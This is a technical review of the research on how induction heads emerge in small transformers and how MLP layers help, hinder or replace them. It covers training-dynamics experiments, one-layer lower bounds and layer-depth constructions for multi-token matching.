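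A two-layer transformer with MLPs first learned to predict the noise token almost every time, within about five steps, and only later formed an induction head. The head attended to the specific output wherever it had followed the trigger, but not to the noise token when that had followed the trigger. When Chen and colleagues removed the second-layer MLP from the trained model, the probability of the specific output rose from about one half to 0.98, so that MLP had evidently stored the link from the trigger to the noise token.

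They calculated how one gradient step changes each component of a simplified model. Suppose the vocabulary has N ordinary tokens and the noise token follows the trigger with probability α. A linear feed-forward layer raises the noise token's logit above the others by about α times the layer's learning rate. The attention layer's value matrix raises it by only about α/N times the matrix's learning rate, because the head is still averaging over many different tokens. The number of training sequences needed to make the value matrix reliable is proportional to N, while the number needed for the feed-forward layer barely grows with N.

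Without feed-forward layers, the trained model stored the noise in the value matrices of its attention heads, along with the information it needed for copying. Simplifying one of these matrices slightly improved the prediction of the specific output, though clearly less than removing an MLP did, and simplifying it further destroyed the model's performance. Attention can therefore store fixed word statistics, but they are harder to separate from copying there than in an MLP. The embeddings were frozen here too, so the experiment probably overstates how much an ordinary attention-only model would use its heads to store these statistics.

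The clean separation also depends on the model's architecture. With MLPs in both layers, removing the first MLP made the model predict noise more often. When Chen and colleagues replaced the second MLP with a linear layer, removing the first MLP gave the best predictions.

Pythia 1B shows a similar conflict. Simplifying some of its MLP matrices lowered the probability of "the" after "Madrid is located in" from 49.9% to 2.7%, and raised that of "Spain" from 7.9% to 30.0%. "Spain" is not in the prompt, so this gain does not come from induction. A better test used 100 sentences whose right answer was a name mentioned earlier, as in the example with Anna and Ben. At training step 14,000, the simplification raised the ratio of the name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3.

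### Memorising answers that the context also provides

Noise and specific outputs require different predictions, so a model needs to learn both. Memorising and reading the context compete more strongly when they give the same answer. Reddy (2023) studied this in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, using a network with two single-head attention layers followed by a three-layer MLP classifier. The network has no MLP between its attention layers, but the classifier can memorise.

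In each sequence, the network sees eight items with their labels and then a target item to label. The items are noisy versions of K fixed patterns, or classes, and each class has one of 32 labels. The target's class normally appears among the eight items, so the network can either copy its label from the context or memorise the label of every class. Reddy measured memorisation using targets whose class was missing from the context, and measured use of the context using new classes that the network could not have memorised.

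The network was more likely to learn to use the context when there were more classes, more variation within each class and more examples of the target's class in a sequence. The first two make memorising slower, and the third makes the context easier to use. When some training sequences lacked the target's class, the network always ended up memorising, because it could not solve those sequences from the context. Mixing in sequences with new classes made it learn both to memorise and to use the context.

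Both also appeared when a class's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, as in Zipf's law, which word frequencies roughly follow. The network memorised the common classes and used the context for the rare ones. In language, this would correspond to storing "Barack Obama" in the weights while relying on induction for an unfamiliar surname.

### Why the induction head appears abruptly

In Reddy's runs, accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network picked a label from the context roughly at random, which raised its chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. At the jump, the first head began to attend from each label to the item before it, and the second began to attend from the target to the correct label.

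Reddy explained the jump with a simplified model of the loss. The strength of previous-token attention is β₁, and the strength of matching in the second layer is α. With N items in the context, the second head's score for the right label is

y = α · e^β₁ / (e^β₁ + N)

and the attention on that label is e^y / (e^y + 2N). With N = 8, the two strengths do little separately.

| β₁ | α | Attention on the right label |
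|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 0 | 5 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 87.8% |

A third strength, ξ, measures how well the classifier turns an attended label into the right output. If all three strengths start at zero, changing α or β₁ alone has no effect on the loss. The loss initially has a nonzero slope only with respect to ξ, of size (L − N) / (L(2N + 1)), where L is the total number of labels. For L = 32 and N = 8, this is 0.044. As ξ grows, improving the attention starts to reduce the loss, and each improvement in one layer increases the benefit of improving the other.

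If every label appears in every context, L equals N and the initial slope is zero. Guessing among the labels in the context then doesn't help, so the network has no easy first step. Only two of six runs in this setting learned to use the context properly.

The early growth of ξ resembles the early learning of W_O² in *Birth of a Transformer*, because in both cases the model first learns to convert the attended information into an output. The calculation needs only a linear output map, so it does not show that MLPs speed up induction, even though the classifier in Reddy's network is an MLP. Reddy adds that sharing weights between the embedding and the unembedding might make the slow phase unnecessary.

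### A race between memorising and using the context

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, worked out how the speed of memorising affects whether a transformer learns to match and copy instead. Their transformer has one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. Each token contains both an item and its binary label, so the task requires matching and copying but no previous-token head. They assumed that the logit is the sum of separate contributions from the MLP and the attention head.

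Let β be the strength of matching and w the strength of copying. Early in training, with N items in the context, they change at the rates

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

Here c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the MLP. Before the MLP has memorised anything, c₁ is about 0.5. If memorising lowers c₁ to 0.05, the common factor in both equations falls to a tenth of its initial value. If c₁ reaches zero before the attention head has finished learning, the head stops learning. At this stage, the head contributes too little to slow the MLP much. Once the head works well, it removes most of the loss, and memorising slows sharply.

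Whether the network memorises or uses the context depends on which it learns faster. The MLP's memorising time grew roughly as K^0.7, where K is the number of items to memorise, and the head's learning time grew in proportion to N, the number of items in the context. The value of K at which the network switches from memorising to using the context should therefore grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. In experiments with the full transformer, the exponent was 1.41. With 100 items in the context, the network switched at about 10,000 different items. Near that point, most of about 250 runs with different starting weights either learned to use the context fairly early or never did.

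Given enough time, the MLP could memorise every set that Nguyen and Reddy tried, up to 50,000 items, so limited storage was not the cause. When weight decay was stronger on the attention layer than on the MLP, the network could first learn to use the context and then gradually lose that ability as the MLP memorised the answers.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar race between memorisation and induction in a two-layer transformer with an MLP in each layer. This model did need a full induction circuit. Each training sequence came from one of K random tables of transition probabilities between ten states. With few tables, the network memorised them and used the context only to identify which table applied. With more tables, it formed an induction circuit and estimated the probabilities from the sequence. With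 an intermediate number, it formed the induction circuit first and later replaced it with memorisation.

The best memorising circuit used the attention and MLP in both layers. The induction circuit's queries, keys and values ran mainly through the first MLP, although Gibson and colleagues note that induction does not require this. It is therefore too simple to say that attention reads the context and MLPs memorise.

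Above the lower threshold, induction appeared at the same time regardless of the number of tables. Adding tables should have made it appear earlier if partial memorising always delayed it, so memorising had probably hardly begun when induction appeared, as the equations for c₁ suggest. In these tasks, competition between memorising and induction mostly affects whether an induction head forms, and has much less effect on when it forms.

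### Do MLPs speed up induction or delay it?

The argument that MLPs speed up induction head formation starts from the observation that they learn word statistics early. Chen and colleagues also found that, for a fixed total number of weights, models with a smaller share in their MLPs had a higher loss on ordinary bigrams after 100 steps. But the attention-only model that Hoogland and colleagues trained also learned these statistics early, long before its induction heads formed.

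Learning bigrams early also does little to strengthen the training signal for induction. The signal on the right token's logit is 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. With 65 equally likely characters, it is 0.985. It rises to 1, an increase of 1.6%, if bigram statistics rule out the right character, and drops to 0.5 if they give that character a probability of one half. Any substantial speed-up would have to come from another source, such as less noise in the updates from other tokens, or attention matrices that no longer need to store word statistics. None of these experiments measured such a speed-up.

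A delay has a clearer mechanism and better experimental support, particularly from Nguyen and Reddy's race. *Birth of a Transformer* adds some evidence from text-like data. When trigger outputs followed ordinary bigram statistics instead of being uniformly random, W_O² and W_K² learned their associations less well. The paper suggests this happened because W_F already predicted many of the outputs, leaving less for the induction head to learn from, and because the outputs were less varied. W_K¹ learned equally well in both cases.

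The synthetic tasks probably exaggerate the delay for language models, because memorising can solve them completely. Olsson and colleagues never repeated a passage in training, so their models could not memorise which rare name would recur in a new passage. Such names would still provide a strong training signal for induction even if MLPs predicted common phrases well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that induction heads emerge in Pythia at around step 1,000, while Chang and Bergen found that the bigram subnetwork in Pythia 1B was at its best at about step 4,000. Induction heads can therefore form before a model has finished learning bigrams, and bigram learning in the MLPs does not prevent this.

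The evidence suggests that induction heads form later when memorised answers can replace the context, but it does not settle whether MLPs make them form earlier or later in language models. Olsson and colleagues saw no clear difference in timing between models with and without MLPs, though the shared learning-rate warm-up could have hidden one. The synthetic studies do not provide a controlled comparison of timing either. In *Birth of a Transformer*, the runs with and without W_F also differ in learning rate, number of triggers and training loss, and Dong and colleagues compare final accuracy, not when induction heads form. The task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* has no fixed word statistics to store, so success on it without MLPs tests neither prediction.

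## How many layers and heads induction needs, with and without MLPs

The one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never formed induction heads, even those with MLPs. Training might have missed a solution, or one layer might not be enough for the task. Theorists have since proved how large a one-layer model would have to be to do the task. They have also worked out how many heads and layers a model needs when a head has to match several tokens instead of one.

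### Can an MLP replace the second attention layer?

In a one-layer transformer, the MLP at the last position receives the current token and the heads' combined output, so all its information about the earlier text comes from that output.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this into a lower bound on the model's size. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that other versions exist. The simple induction circuit, for its part, attends equally to every earlier occurrence. This difference does not affect the lower bound, because the sequences in the proof contain only one earlier occurrence.

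The proof uses three symbols: 0, 1 and a question mark. Take the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and put a marker before each. The marker is a question mark before one chosen bit and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If the third bit is chosen, the sequence is

0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

and the right answer is 1, the bit after the earlier question mark.

A head at the final position scores each token using only that token, its position and the final question mark. The scores of the four bits therefore stay the same wherever the earlier question mark is. The bits affect the head's output only through a short summary, made up of the weighted average of their value vectors and their total weight. Moving the earlier question mark changes which bit the model must output but leaves this summary the same. Together, the summaries from all the heads must therefore contain every bit in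 the sequence.

For a model with one attention layer, h heads, embedding dimension m and p-bit numbers, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length n. With two attention layers, the number of heads and the embedding dimension can stay fixed, and p needs to grow only with the logarithm of n.

The proof allows the model to apply any function to the attention layer's output vector, so a larger MLP cannot get around the bound. It also allows any function of a single token and its position before the attention layer, so adding an MLP at the start of the model would not help either.

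A lower bound for one-layer models has to limit either the precision of the numbers or the size of the MLP. With unlimited precision, a head could give successive bits attention weights in the ratio 1 : ½ : ¼ and so on, so that the binary digits of its output encode the whole sequence. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) points out that a large enough MLP could then compute any function of the text.

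### What the bound means for a real one-layer model

Sanford and colleagues leave the constant in their bound unspecified. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, in *Transformers on Markov data* (2024), give an explicit bound for a slightly harder task, in which the model has to estimate how often each symbol followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. They allow an MLP and layer normalisation. If a one-layer model with H heads and width d gets these frequencies right to within 1/(3T) on every sequence of length T, then

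2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3

The term dp is the number of bits in the heads' combined output, and 2pH covers the sums that the softmax in each head divides by.

For the one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues (H = 12, d = 768, T = 8,192) with 16-bit numbers, the left side is 384 + 12,288 + 2 = 12,674 and the right side is about 2,731. The inequality holds, and would fail only for sequences longer than 38,022 tokens. The bound alone therefore does not explain why one-layer models of this size fail to learn induction.

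A larger vocabulary would make the bound stricter. Both proofs use only three symbols, and each hidden item carries one bit, whereas a random token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries 16 bits. If we extend Sanford and colleagues' argument to that vocabulary, a sequence of 8,192 tokens has about 4,096 hidden tokens, which carry 65,536 bits. The twelve heads' summaries each contain 64 values and a total weight. At 16 bits per number, they hold 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits, about a fifth of what is needed. But for the 512-token passages that Olsson and colleagues used to measure in-context learning, the same calculation gives only 4,096 bits, which would fit in the summaries.

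Lack of space therefore probably doesn't fully explain the failure on short passages. A one-layer model would have to pack the passage into one vector and use its MLP to find the right token in that vector. This is probably much harder to learn than matching a query with a key, which a second attention layer makes possible.

### Giving one layer the previous token

Olsson and colleagues tested this directly by changing how the keys are made. In their smeared-key models, each head h has one additional trainable number αʰ, and its key at position j becomes

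new key(j) = σ(αʰ) · key(j) + (1 − σ(αʰ)) · key(j − 1)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key, and the queries and values do not change. Because each head learns its own mixture, some heads can use the previous token while others ignore it.

The sequence A B C A, with a start token in front, illustrates the effect. Suppose a query for A scores 5 against a key for A and 0 against any other key. The table shows how much the last A attends to B.

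| Share of a position's own key, σ(α) | Attention on B |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary keys) | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 31.6% |
| 0.1 | 94.4% |
| 0 (previous key only) | 97.4% |

A single head can replace the two-layer circuit if each position's key is mixed with the previous position's key and most of the weight is on the previous one. With equal weights, the head cannot distinguish a position that holds A from one just after A. This result does not contradict the lower bounds, which assume that a key depends only on the token at its own position.

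With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. Ordinary one-layer models therefore don't go through it because their keys lack the previous token, which an MLP after the attention layer cannot supply.

It is unclear whether the smeared-key models had MLPs. Olsson and colleagues say these models were otherwise built and trained like their small models, only some of which had MLPs. They analysed 34 models in all, 30 of which belong to the other series. The remaining four would fit one-layer and two-layer models, each with and without smeared keys. Olsson and colleagues therefore seem to have tested smeared keys either only in attention-only models or only in models with MLPs, although they gave this evidence the same grade for both kinds.

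The change does not depend on MLPs. The post *using mechanistic interpretability to find in distribution* uses it in one-layer and two-layer models without MLPs or layer normalisation.

### Matching several tokens without MLPs

Trained induction heads often match more than one token, as the tests on two-layer attention-only models showed. A kth-order induction head attends most strongly to positions where the k preceding tokens match the last k tokens of the text. In the sequence a b c d b e a b, an ordinary induction head divides its attention between c and e, because both followed b. A second-order head attends to c, because only c followed the pair a b.

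A two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLP can perform ordinary induction. Wang, E and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Transformers Get Rich* that such a model can approximate ideal induction as closely as desired, with an error that does not grow with the length of the text. The error depends on how much more attention the first head gives to the previous token than to the ones before it.

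Matching a longer run of tokens takes more heads or more layers. Rajaraman and colleagues show that a two-layer attention-only model can match k tokens if its first layer has k heads. One head attends one token back, another two tokens back, and so on, so each position holds a separate copy of each of the previous k tokens. The second-layer head adds up the matches. If each match adds 5 to the attention score, a position with eight matches gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much attention as a position with seven.

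*How Transformers Get Rich* similarly concludes that the number of first-layer heads needed for a good approximation grows in proportion to the length of the match.

A model with only one head per layer can use more layers instead of more heads. In the construction by Rajaraman and colleagues, each layer doubles the number of tokens that a position has information about. The first layer combines each token with the one before it, giving two tokens. The second combines each position with the position two places back, giving four, and the third reaches four places back, giving eight.

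To match k tokens, a position must gather its own token and the k before it, which takes log₂(k + 1) layers, rounded up. The preprint by Rajaraman and colleagues gives this as the total number of layers, and the later conference version repeats the formula. For k = 1, the formula gives one layer, but the same paper uses two layers for ordinary induction, and Sanford and colleagues prove that one small layer is not enough.

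The formula appears to leave out the final layer, which compares the histories after the earlier layers have gathered them. Adding it gives two layers for k = 1. The paper's own lower bound supports this correction, because the printed formula gives three layers for k = 6 and k = 7, which the bound rules out.

### How firm the lower bound on depth is

Let H₁, H₂ and so on be the numbers of heads in successive layers. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the last layer of an L-layer attention-only model cannot contain a kth-order induction head if

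(H₁ + 1)(H₂ + 1) … (H₍L₋₁₎ + 1) ≤ k − 2

With one head per layer, the left side is 2^(L − 1). A two-layer model needs at least k − 2 heads in its first layer, close to the k heads used in the construction. The table compares the number of layers in models with one head per layer.

| Tokens to match, k | Printed formula | Construction with the final layer counted | Fewest layers the bound allows |
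|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 16 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The bound relies on the strong assumption that, in every layer except the last, a head's attention depends only on positions, not on which tokens are there. This allows previous-token heads but rules out heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Rajaraman and colleagues support the assumption with a two-layer, one-head model trained on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The model's first-layer attention pattern hardly changed across 100 test sequences. This is reasonable evidence that the assumption holds for ordinary induction, but little evidence that it holds for deeper models or longer matches.

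The bound also covers only one way of making the prediction. A model could estimate what usually follows the last k tokens without any head that attends most strongly to exact matches.

### What layer normalisation adds

With layer normalisation and MLPs, Rajaraman and colleagues need only three layers with one head each, however large k is. Their construction stores a whole history in one vector. Give each vocabulary token its own one-hot vector and write e(x) for the vector of token x. The history ending at position i becomes

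z(i) = 2·e(x(i)) + 4·e(x(i−1)) + … + 2ᵏ·e(x(i−k+1))

A single head can attend to the last k tokens with weights that double with each step back. For the history a, b, a, its output is then 2a + 4b + 8a = 10a + 4b, up to a constant factor, where a and b are the tokens' vectors. Since 10 can only be 2 + 8, a must be both the most recent token and the third most recent.

The next step is to find an earlier position with the same history. An ordinary attention score is a dot product, and here it picks the wrong position. The dot product of 10a + 4b with itself is 100 + 16 = 116, but its dot product with 14a, the vector for the history a, a, a, is 140 because 14a is longer.

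Normalisation fixes this by scaling every vector to length 1. The right history then scores 1, and a, a, a scores 140 / (14 × √116), or about 0.93. No other history can score 1, because the weights in every history add up to the same total (14 for k = 3), so two of these vectors point in the same direction only if they are identical.

In the full construction, the first layer builds a vector for the history that ends at the current token, and the second layer builds one for the history that ends one token earlier. The third layer compares the first-layer vector at the end of the text with the second-layer vector at every earlier position to find the tokens that followed the same history.

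In this construction, the MLPs only copy the history vector to a separate part of the residual stream so that normalisation acts on that vector alone. Their non-linearity has no effect because the values they copy are never negative. The reduction from a growing number of layers to three therefore comes from normalisation, not from the MLPs' non-linearity.

This matters for comparisons with trained models because Rajaraman and colleagues use "attention-only" for models with neither MLPs nor layer normalisation, while the attention-only models of Elhage and Olsson's group kept layer normalisation. Such a model might be able to use the same trick if the history made up most of the residual stream vector, since normalising the whole vector would then approximately normalise the history. Rajaraman and colleagues do not prove this, but their lower bound on depth does not rule it out.

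Storing a long history in one vector also requires very precise attention. Suppose k = 8 and one history is all a, while the other differs only in its most recent token, b. Their vectors are 510a and 508a + 2b, and after normalisation their dot product is about 0.999992. To give the exact match 148 times as much attention as the near match, the head would have to multiply its scores by about 645,000. With eight separate heads in the first layer, one mismatch lowers the sum by 1, so multiplying by 5 is enough. A model with more heads can therefore match long histories much more reliably, even if one head is enough in principle.

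### What the MLP adds in a two-layer model

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces the number of layers from three to two. The simpler of its two constructions replaces a layer with an additional head, so the first layer has two heads. One builds the history ending at the current token, and the other builds the history ending one token earlier. The second layer compares the two histories.

The other construction has only one head in each layer and needs the MLP. The first head builds only the history that ends one token earlier. The MLP then computes the history that ends at the current token, using the overlap between the two histories, which differ by only one token at each end.

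Take the sequence c a b a with k = 3. The construction weights the tokens by powers of three. At the last a, the head gives b a weight of 3, the earlier a a weight of 9 and c a weight of 27, so it produces a multiple of

3b + 9a + 27c

The vector that the MLP needs gives the current a a weight of 1, b a weight of 3 and the earlier a a weight of 9, which makes 10a + 3b. It can get there by adding the current token and removing the oldest one:

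(3b + 9a + 27c) + a − 27c = 10a + 3b

The residual stream already holds the current token, but the MLP has to identify the oldest one. Attention weights add up to one, so the head's output is 0.08b + 0.23a + 0.69c. The oldest token has more than two thirds of the weight for any k, so no other token can reach one half. A neuron for each vocabulary token can therefore subtract 0.5 from that token's weight and apply ReLU, which leaves only the neuron for c active.

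Its output here is 0.19, but it would be larger if c also appeared elsewhere in the history. Normalisation scales this output to exactly 1, so the model can subtract the right multiple of c. A linear layer could not do this, because it would respond to every token in proportion to its weight.

The second attention layer normalises both histories and compares them as before. The MLP replaces an attention head here, but only because the first layer has already brought all the necessary tokens to the position. A one-layer model has no later head that could use the MLP's output.

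The paper also uses a more elaborate MLP than an ordinary transformer layer has, with three layers, normalisation and skip connections. Like the three-layer construction, the two-layer one needs a residual stream of width 6S + 3 for a vocabulary of S tokens. For the 65,536-token vocabulary of Olsson and colleagues, the width would be 393,219, or 512 times that of their small models. A model of ordinary width would have to store overlapping versions of these vectors, and could easily lose small differences between histories. The proof shows that suitable weights exist for two layers, but not that training would find them.

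### Matches that attention scores cannot express

In these constructions, tokens match only if they are identical. *How Transformers Get Rich* also considers induction heads that compare histories by an arbitrary measure of similarity, and it adds an MLP for these heads.

An attention score is a sum of comparisons between parts of the query and parts of the key. If the residual stream holds separate copies of two recent tokens, the score for an earlier position is one number that depends on the first token of its history plus another that depends on the second. A head with such scores cannot favor two-token histories where both tokens match the current history, or neither does, over those where only one matches. For example, if the vocabulary is a and b and the current history is aa, the head would have to score both aa and bb higher than ab and ba. This is impossible because the scores of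 aa and bb add up to the same total as those of ab and ba, since each pair contains a and b once in each place.

An MLP between the two attention layers can compute a new number for each combination of tokens, which the second head can then compare. Wang, E and colleagues prove that two layers with enough heads and wide enough MLPs can approximate any sufficiently regular measure of similarity. Their bound on the error has one part that falls as the number of heads H grows and another that falls as the MLP width M grows:

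error ≤ A(C/H)^q + B · L^(1/(1+2α)) / M^(α/(1+3α))

L is the length of the text. A, B and C do not depend on L or M, and q can be any positive whole number, although C grows with q. The number α describes how regular the similarity measure is. If α is 1, the second part is proportional to L^(1/3) / M^(1/4), so if the text doubles in length, the MLP must be about 2.5 times as wide to keep this part constant.

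This guarantees that a certain width is enough, but doesn't prove that a model needs it. It does identify a kind of matching for which an MLP is useful even when the attention layers can already do ordinary induction.

### Writing an MLP as attention heads

Attention heads can also implement MLP layers. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) shows how to turn each MLP neuron into an attention head. The neurons use the activation function SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ is the logistic function from the smeared-key formula.

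The head that replaces a neuron can attend to only two places, the current position and a special bias token added to the text. Let x be the neuron's input. The head gives the current position a score of 0 and the bias token a score of −x. Softmax then gives the current position a weight of

1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) = σ(x)

The value at the current position is x times the neuron's output weights, and the value at the bias token is zero. The head therefore outputs x · σ(x) times those weights, as the neuron did. If x is 2, the current position gets 88.1% of the attention and the head outputs 1.76 times the weights. If x is −2, the current position gets 11.9% and the head outputs −0.24 times the weights.

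Other common activation functions work approximately. The error in a neuron's activation is at most about 0.02 for GELU and can be made as small as desired for ReLU.

Replacing an MLP with ℓ neurons takes ℓ attention heads. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer, and Huben and Morris calculate that replacing its MLPs would take another 49,152 per layer, or 512 times as many. Each MLP in Olsson and colleagues' small models has 3,072 neurons, so each layer would need 3,072 heads in addition to its 12. The added heads are much smaller than ordinary ones because each works with a single number, but running them separately would be slower than running the original MLP.

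Ordinary attention is not restricted to two positions, but Huben and Morris show that a model's weights can approximate this restriction. The residual stream needs one extra dimension for every position in the context window, and for GPT-2 some attention scores must increase by more than a billion.

Replacing the MLP in a one-layer transformer with attention heads gives an attention-only model with two attention layers, but it still cannot do induction efficiently. At each position, the new heads attend only to that position and the bias token, so they move no information between tokens. The one-layer bound depends on how many times a model can move information between tokens, not on how many attention layers it has.

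In principle, the conversion extends the exact analysis of attention-only models to models with MLPs. With every attention pattern fixed, each head that replaces a neuron multiplies its input by a fixed number, and the logits are again a sum of separate terms, apart from the effect of layer normalisation. The difficulty is the number of terms. A two-layer attention-only model with twelve heads per layer has 13 × 13 = 169. Adding the neurons of two MLPs as heads raises this to 13 × 3,073 × 13 × 3,073, or about 1.6 billion.

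## Training experiments on synthetic tasks, with and without the MLP

Proofs about layers and heads show which circuits a transformer can represent, but not which ones it learns in training. To study training, researchers mostly use small transformers on artificial tasks, where they know the right answer and can repeat training many times. Most of these transformers have no MLP layers, usually on the grounds that the task can be solved without them. Even if the finished circuit does not need MLPs, adding them could change how long it takes to form or what the model learns instead.

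### Why the circuit appears suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers with a width of 64 and eight heads per layer. Each sequence had two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that repeated one of the characters. The model had to give the matching label. The researchers drew the labels at random for every sequence, so no character had a fixed label to memorise.

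The model first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, induction heads formed and accuracy jumped to 99.99%. The model also did well on held-out characters and held-out label pairs.

To find the cause of the jump, they used clamping, which fixes part of the model's activity at ideal values throughout training while the rest learns. A version of their toy example with single numbers shows why this helps. Suppose the model outputs a·b·c, the correct output is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The slope of the loss with respect to a has size (1 − abc)·bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If b and c are clamped at 1 instead, it is 0.9, about 90 times as large. When all three learn together, each improves slowly until the others have grown, so the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly. With b and c clamped, the error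 shrinks smoothly from the start.

The table shows what happened when they clamped parts of the induction circuit.

| Clamped | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention of one head | The rest of the circuit | Much the same |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
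| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the phase change comes mainly from three interacting subcircuits. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second matches queries with keys in the induction head, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier accounts focused on the first two. Measuring each subcircuit during normal training would have separated them less clearly, because copying also seems to emerge suddenly there.

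*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives a similar division mathematically. In its labelling task, the N items and their labels are random vectors of length D. The proof uses a simplified transformer in which each attention layer places its output beside the existing vector instead of adding it, one matrix replaces the query and key matrices, and there are no value matrices. This leaves 28D² weights, or 7,168 when D is 16.

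If all the weights start at zero and every step uses the whole data distribution, the weights can change in only 19 independent ways, however large D and N are. This is because rotating all the item vectors together leaves the data distribution unchanged, so training cannot favour any direction. Each block of weights must therefore remain a combination of a few fixed matrices, with 19 coefficients in total.

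Only three of these numbers become large: the strengths of previous-item attention (α), matching (β) and output (γ). Reddy had built the same three quantities into a simplified model by hand. When the researchers trained only these three, the loss fell in nearly the same way, but slightly sooner.

The three strengths also grow in a fixed order. At the start, γ grows at a rate of 1/N, because even an untrained head passes on a little of the right label. Once γ is close to 1, β grows at about 1/(2N²), because the useful signal passes through two layers, both of which spread their attention almost evenly. The rate for α is roughly β times the rate for β, so α barely grows until β has grown. Raising N from 10 pairs to 20 lowers the initial rate for γ from 0.1 to 0.05 and for β from 0.005 to 0.00125. The total time therefore grows as N². This last result also assumes that all the vectors are at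 right angles and that the question is always about the last pair.

An ordinary MLP would break the symmetry argument. ReLU acts on each number separately, so its effect depends on the direction of the vector. For example, rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees and then applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0), but applying ReLU before the rotation gives (0.71, 0.71). The reduction to 19 numbers therefore depends on leaving out the MLP, though the task itself may not. Neither study reports a matching run with MLP layers.

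### Simpler solutions that delay it

In the image task, the data affected the three subcircuits differently. Adding characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Either addition delayed the phase change. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though they did not test this.

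A model may also find an easier solution first. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each sequence used a new random table of probabilities, usually for two or three symbols, so the model had to estimate the table from the sequence.

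Take the sequence a b a b a b a. Counting single symbols (unigrams) makes a slightly more likely to come next, since it has appeared four times and b three times. Counting pairs (bigrams) favours b, which has followed a all three times. If every table is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability of symbol j after symbol i is

(times j followed i + 1) / (times any symbol followed i + number of symbols)

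which gives b a probability of 4/5. An induction head can make this kind of estimate because it divides its attention among all the symbols that followed earlier copies of the current one.

The model first gave every symbol the same probability. It soon began predicting from unigram frequencies, continued that way for a long time, and then switched rapidly to bigram frequencies, ending close to the best possible loss. A one-layer model never switched to bigrams.

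The unigram stage seems to slow the model's learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained on chains in which unigram counts carry no information, the model learned bigrams much faster, even when they tested it on the original chains. Their analysis of a simplified linear model suggests why. The first update strengthens matching in the second layer, but in the first layer it mostly strengthens attention to the current symbol, which fits the unigram solution. Attention to the previous symbol becomes dominant only after the second update. Before the first layer settles, it also starts to favour positions an odd number of steps back, although only the position one step back is useful. The full transformer also favoured these odd-numbered positions, but the evidence that its second layer learns first was less clear.

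Both unigram and bigram counting use attention, so an attention-only model can delay its own induction head. Memorising can also delay it. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the symmetry argument to a broad class of tasks that includes matching several tokens and chaining several induction steps. It also gives common tokens a usual partner that the model can memorise, while rare tokens never occur twice in training. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, 28 numbers then describe the attention and output weights. Four of them matter, the three strengths of the induction head and one for the memorised partners.

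The fourth number grows first. It belongs to the final linear layer, which reads the current token directly, so this model memorises without an MLP. Let r be the share of questions about rare tokens, and v the share of common tokens followed by something other than their usual partner. Once the model has memorised the partners, the average training signal for the induction head shrinks to a fraction

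r + (1 − r)v

of its former size, provided the vocabulary is large. If r is 10% and v is 20%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Repetition works in the opposite direction. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the signal is about b times as strong.

This supports the idea that memorising delays induction, and shows that the delay can occur without an MLP. An MLP could still lengthen the delay, since it can store associations that a single linear layer cannot, such as ones that depend on two tokens together. Musat and colleagues use attention-only models throughout, so their experiments don't measure how large this effect would be.

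### Which heads form the circuit

With eight heads in each layer, the image model formed several induction heads, although one would have been enough. Removing any one of them except the strongest hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy was about 98% after removing only the strongest, and also after removing all the others. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and the induction heads used the output of more than one of them.

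Removing heads one at a time can therefore miss backups even when there is no MLP to combine the heads' outputs. In the four-layer model with MLPs from Olsson and colleagues, no small group of heads stood out in the ablations. The MLP layers may have hidden the heads' effects, but duplication among the heads could also have hidden them. Duplicate heads are useful during training. When Singh and colleagues trained models with a single second-layer head, all of them solved the task, but their phase changes came later.

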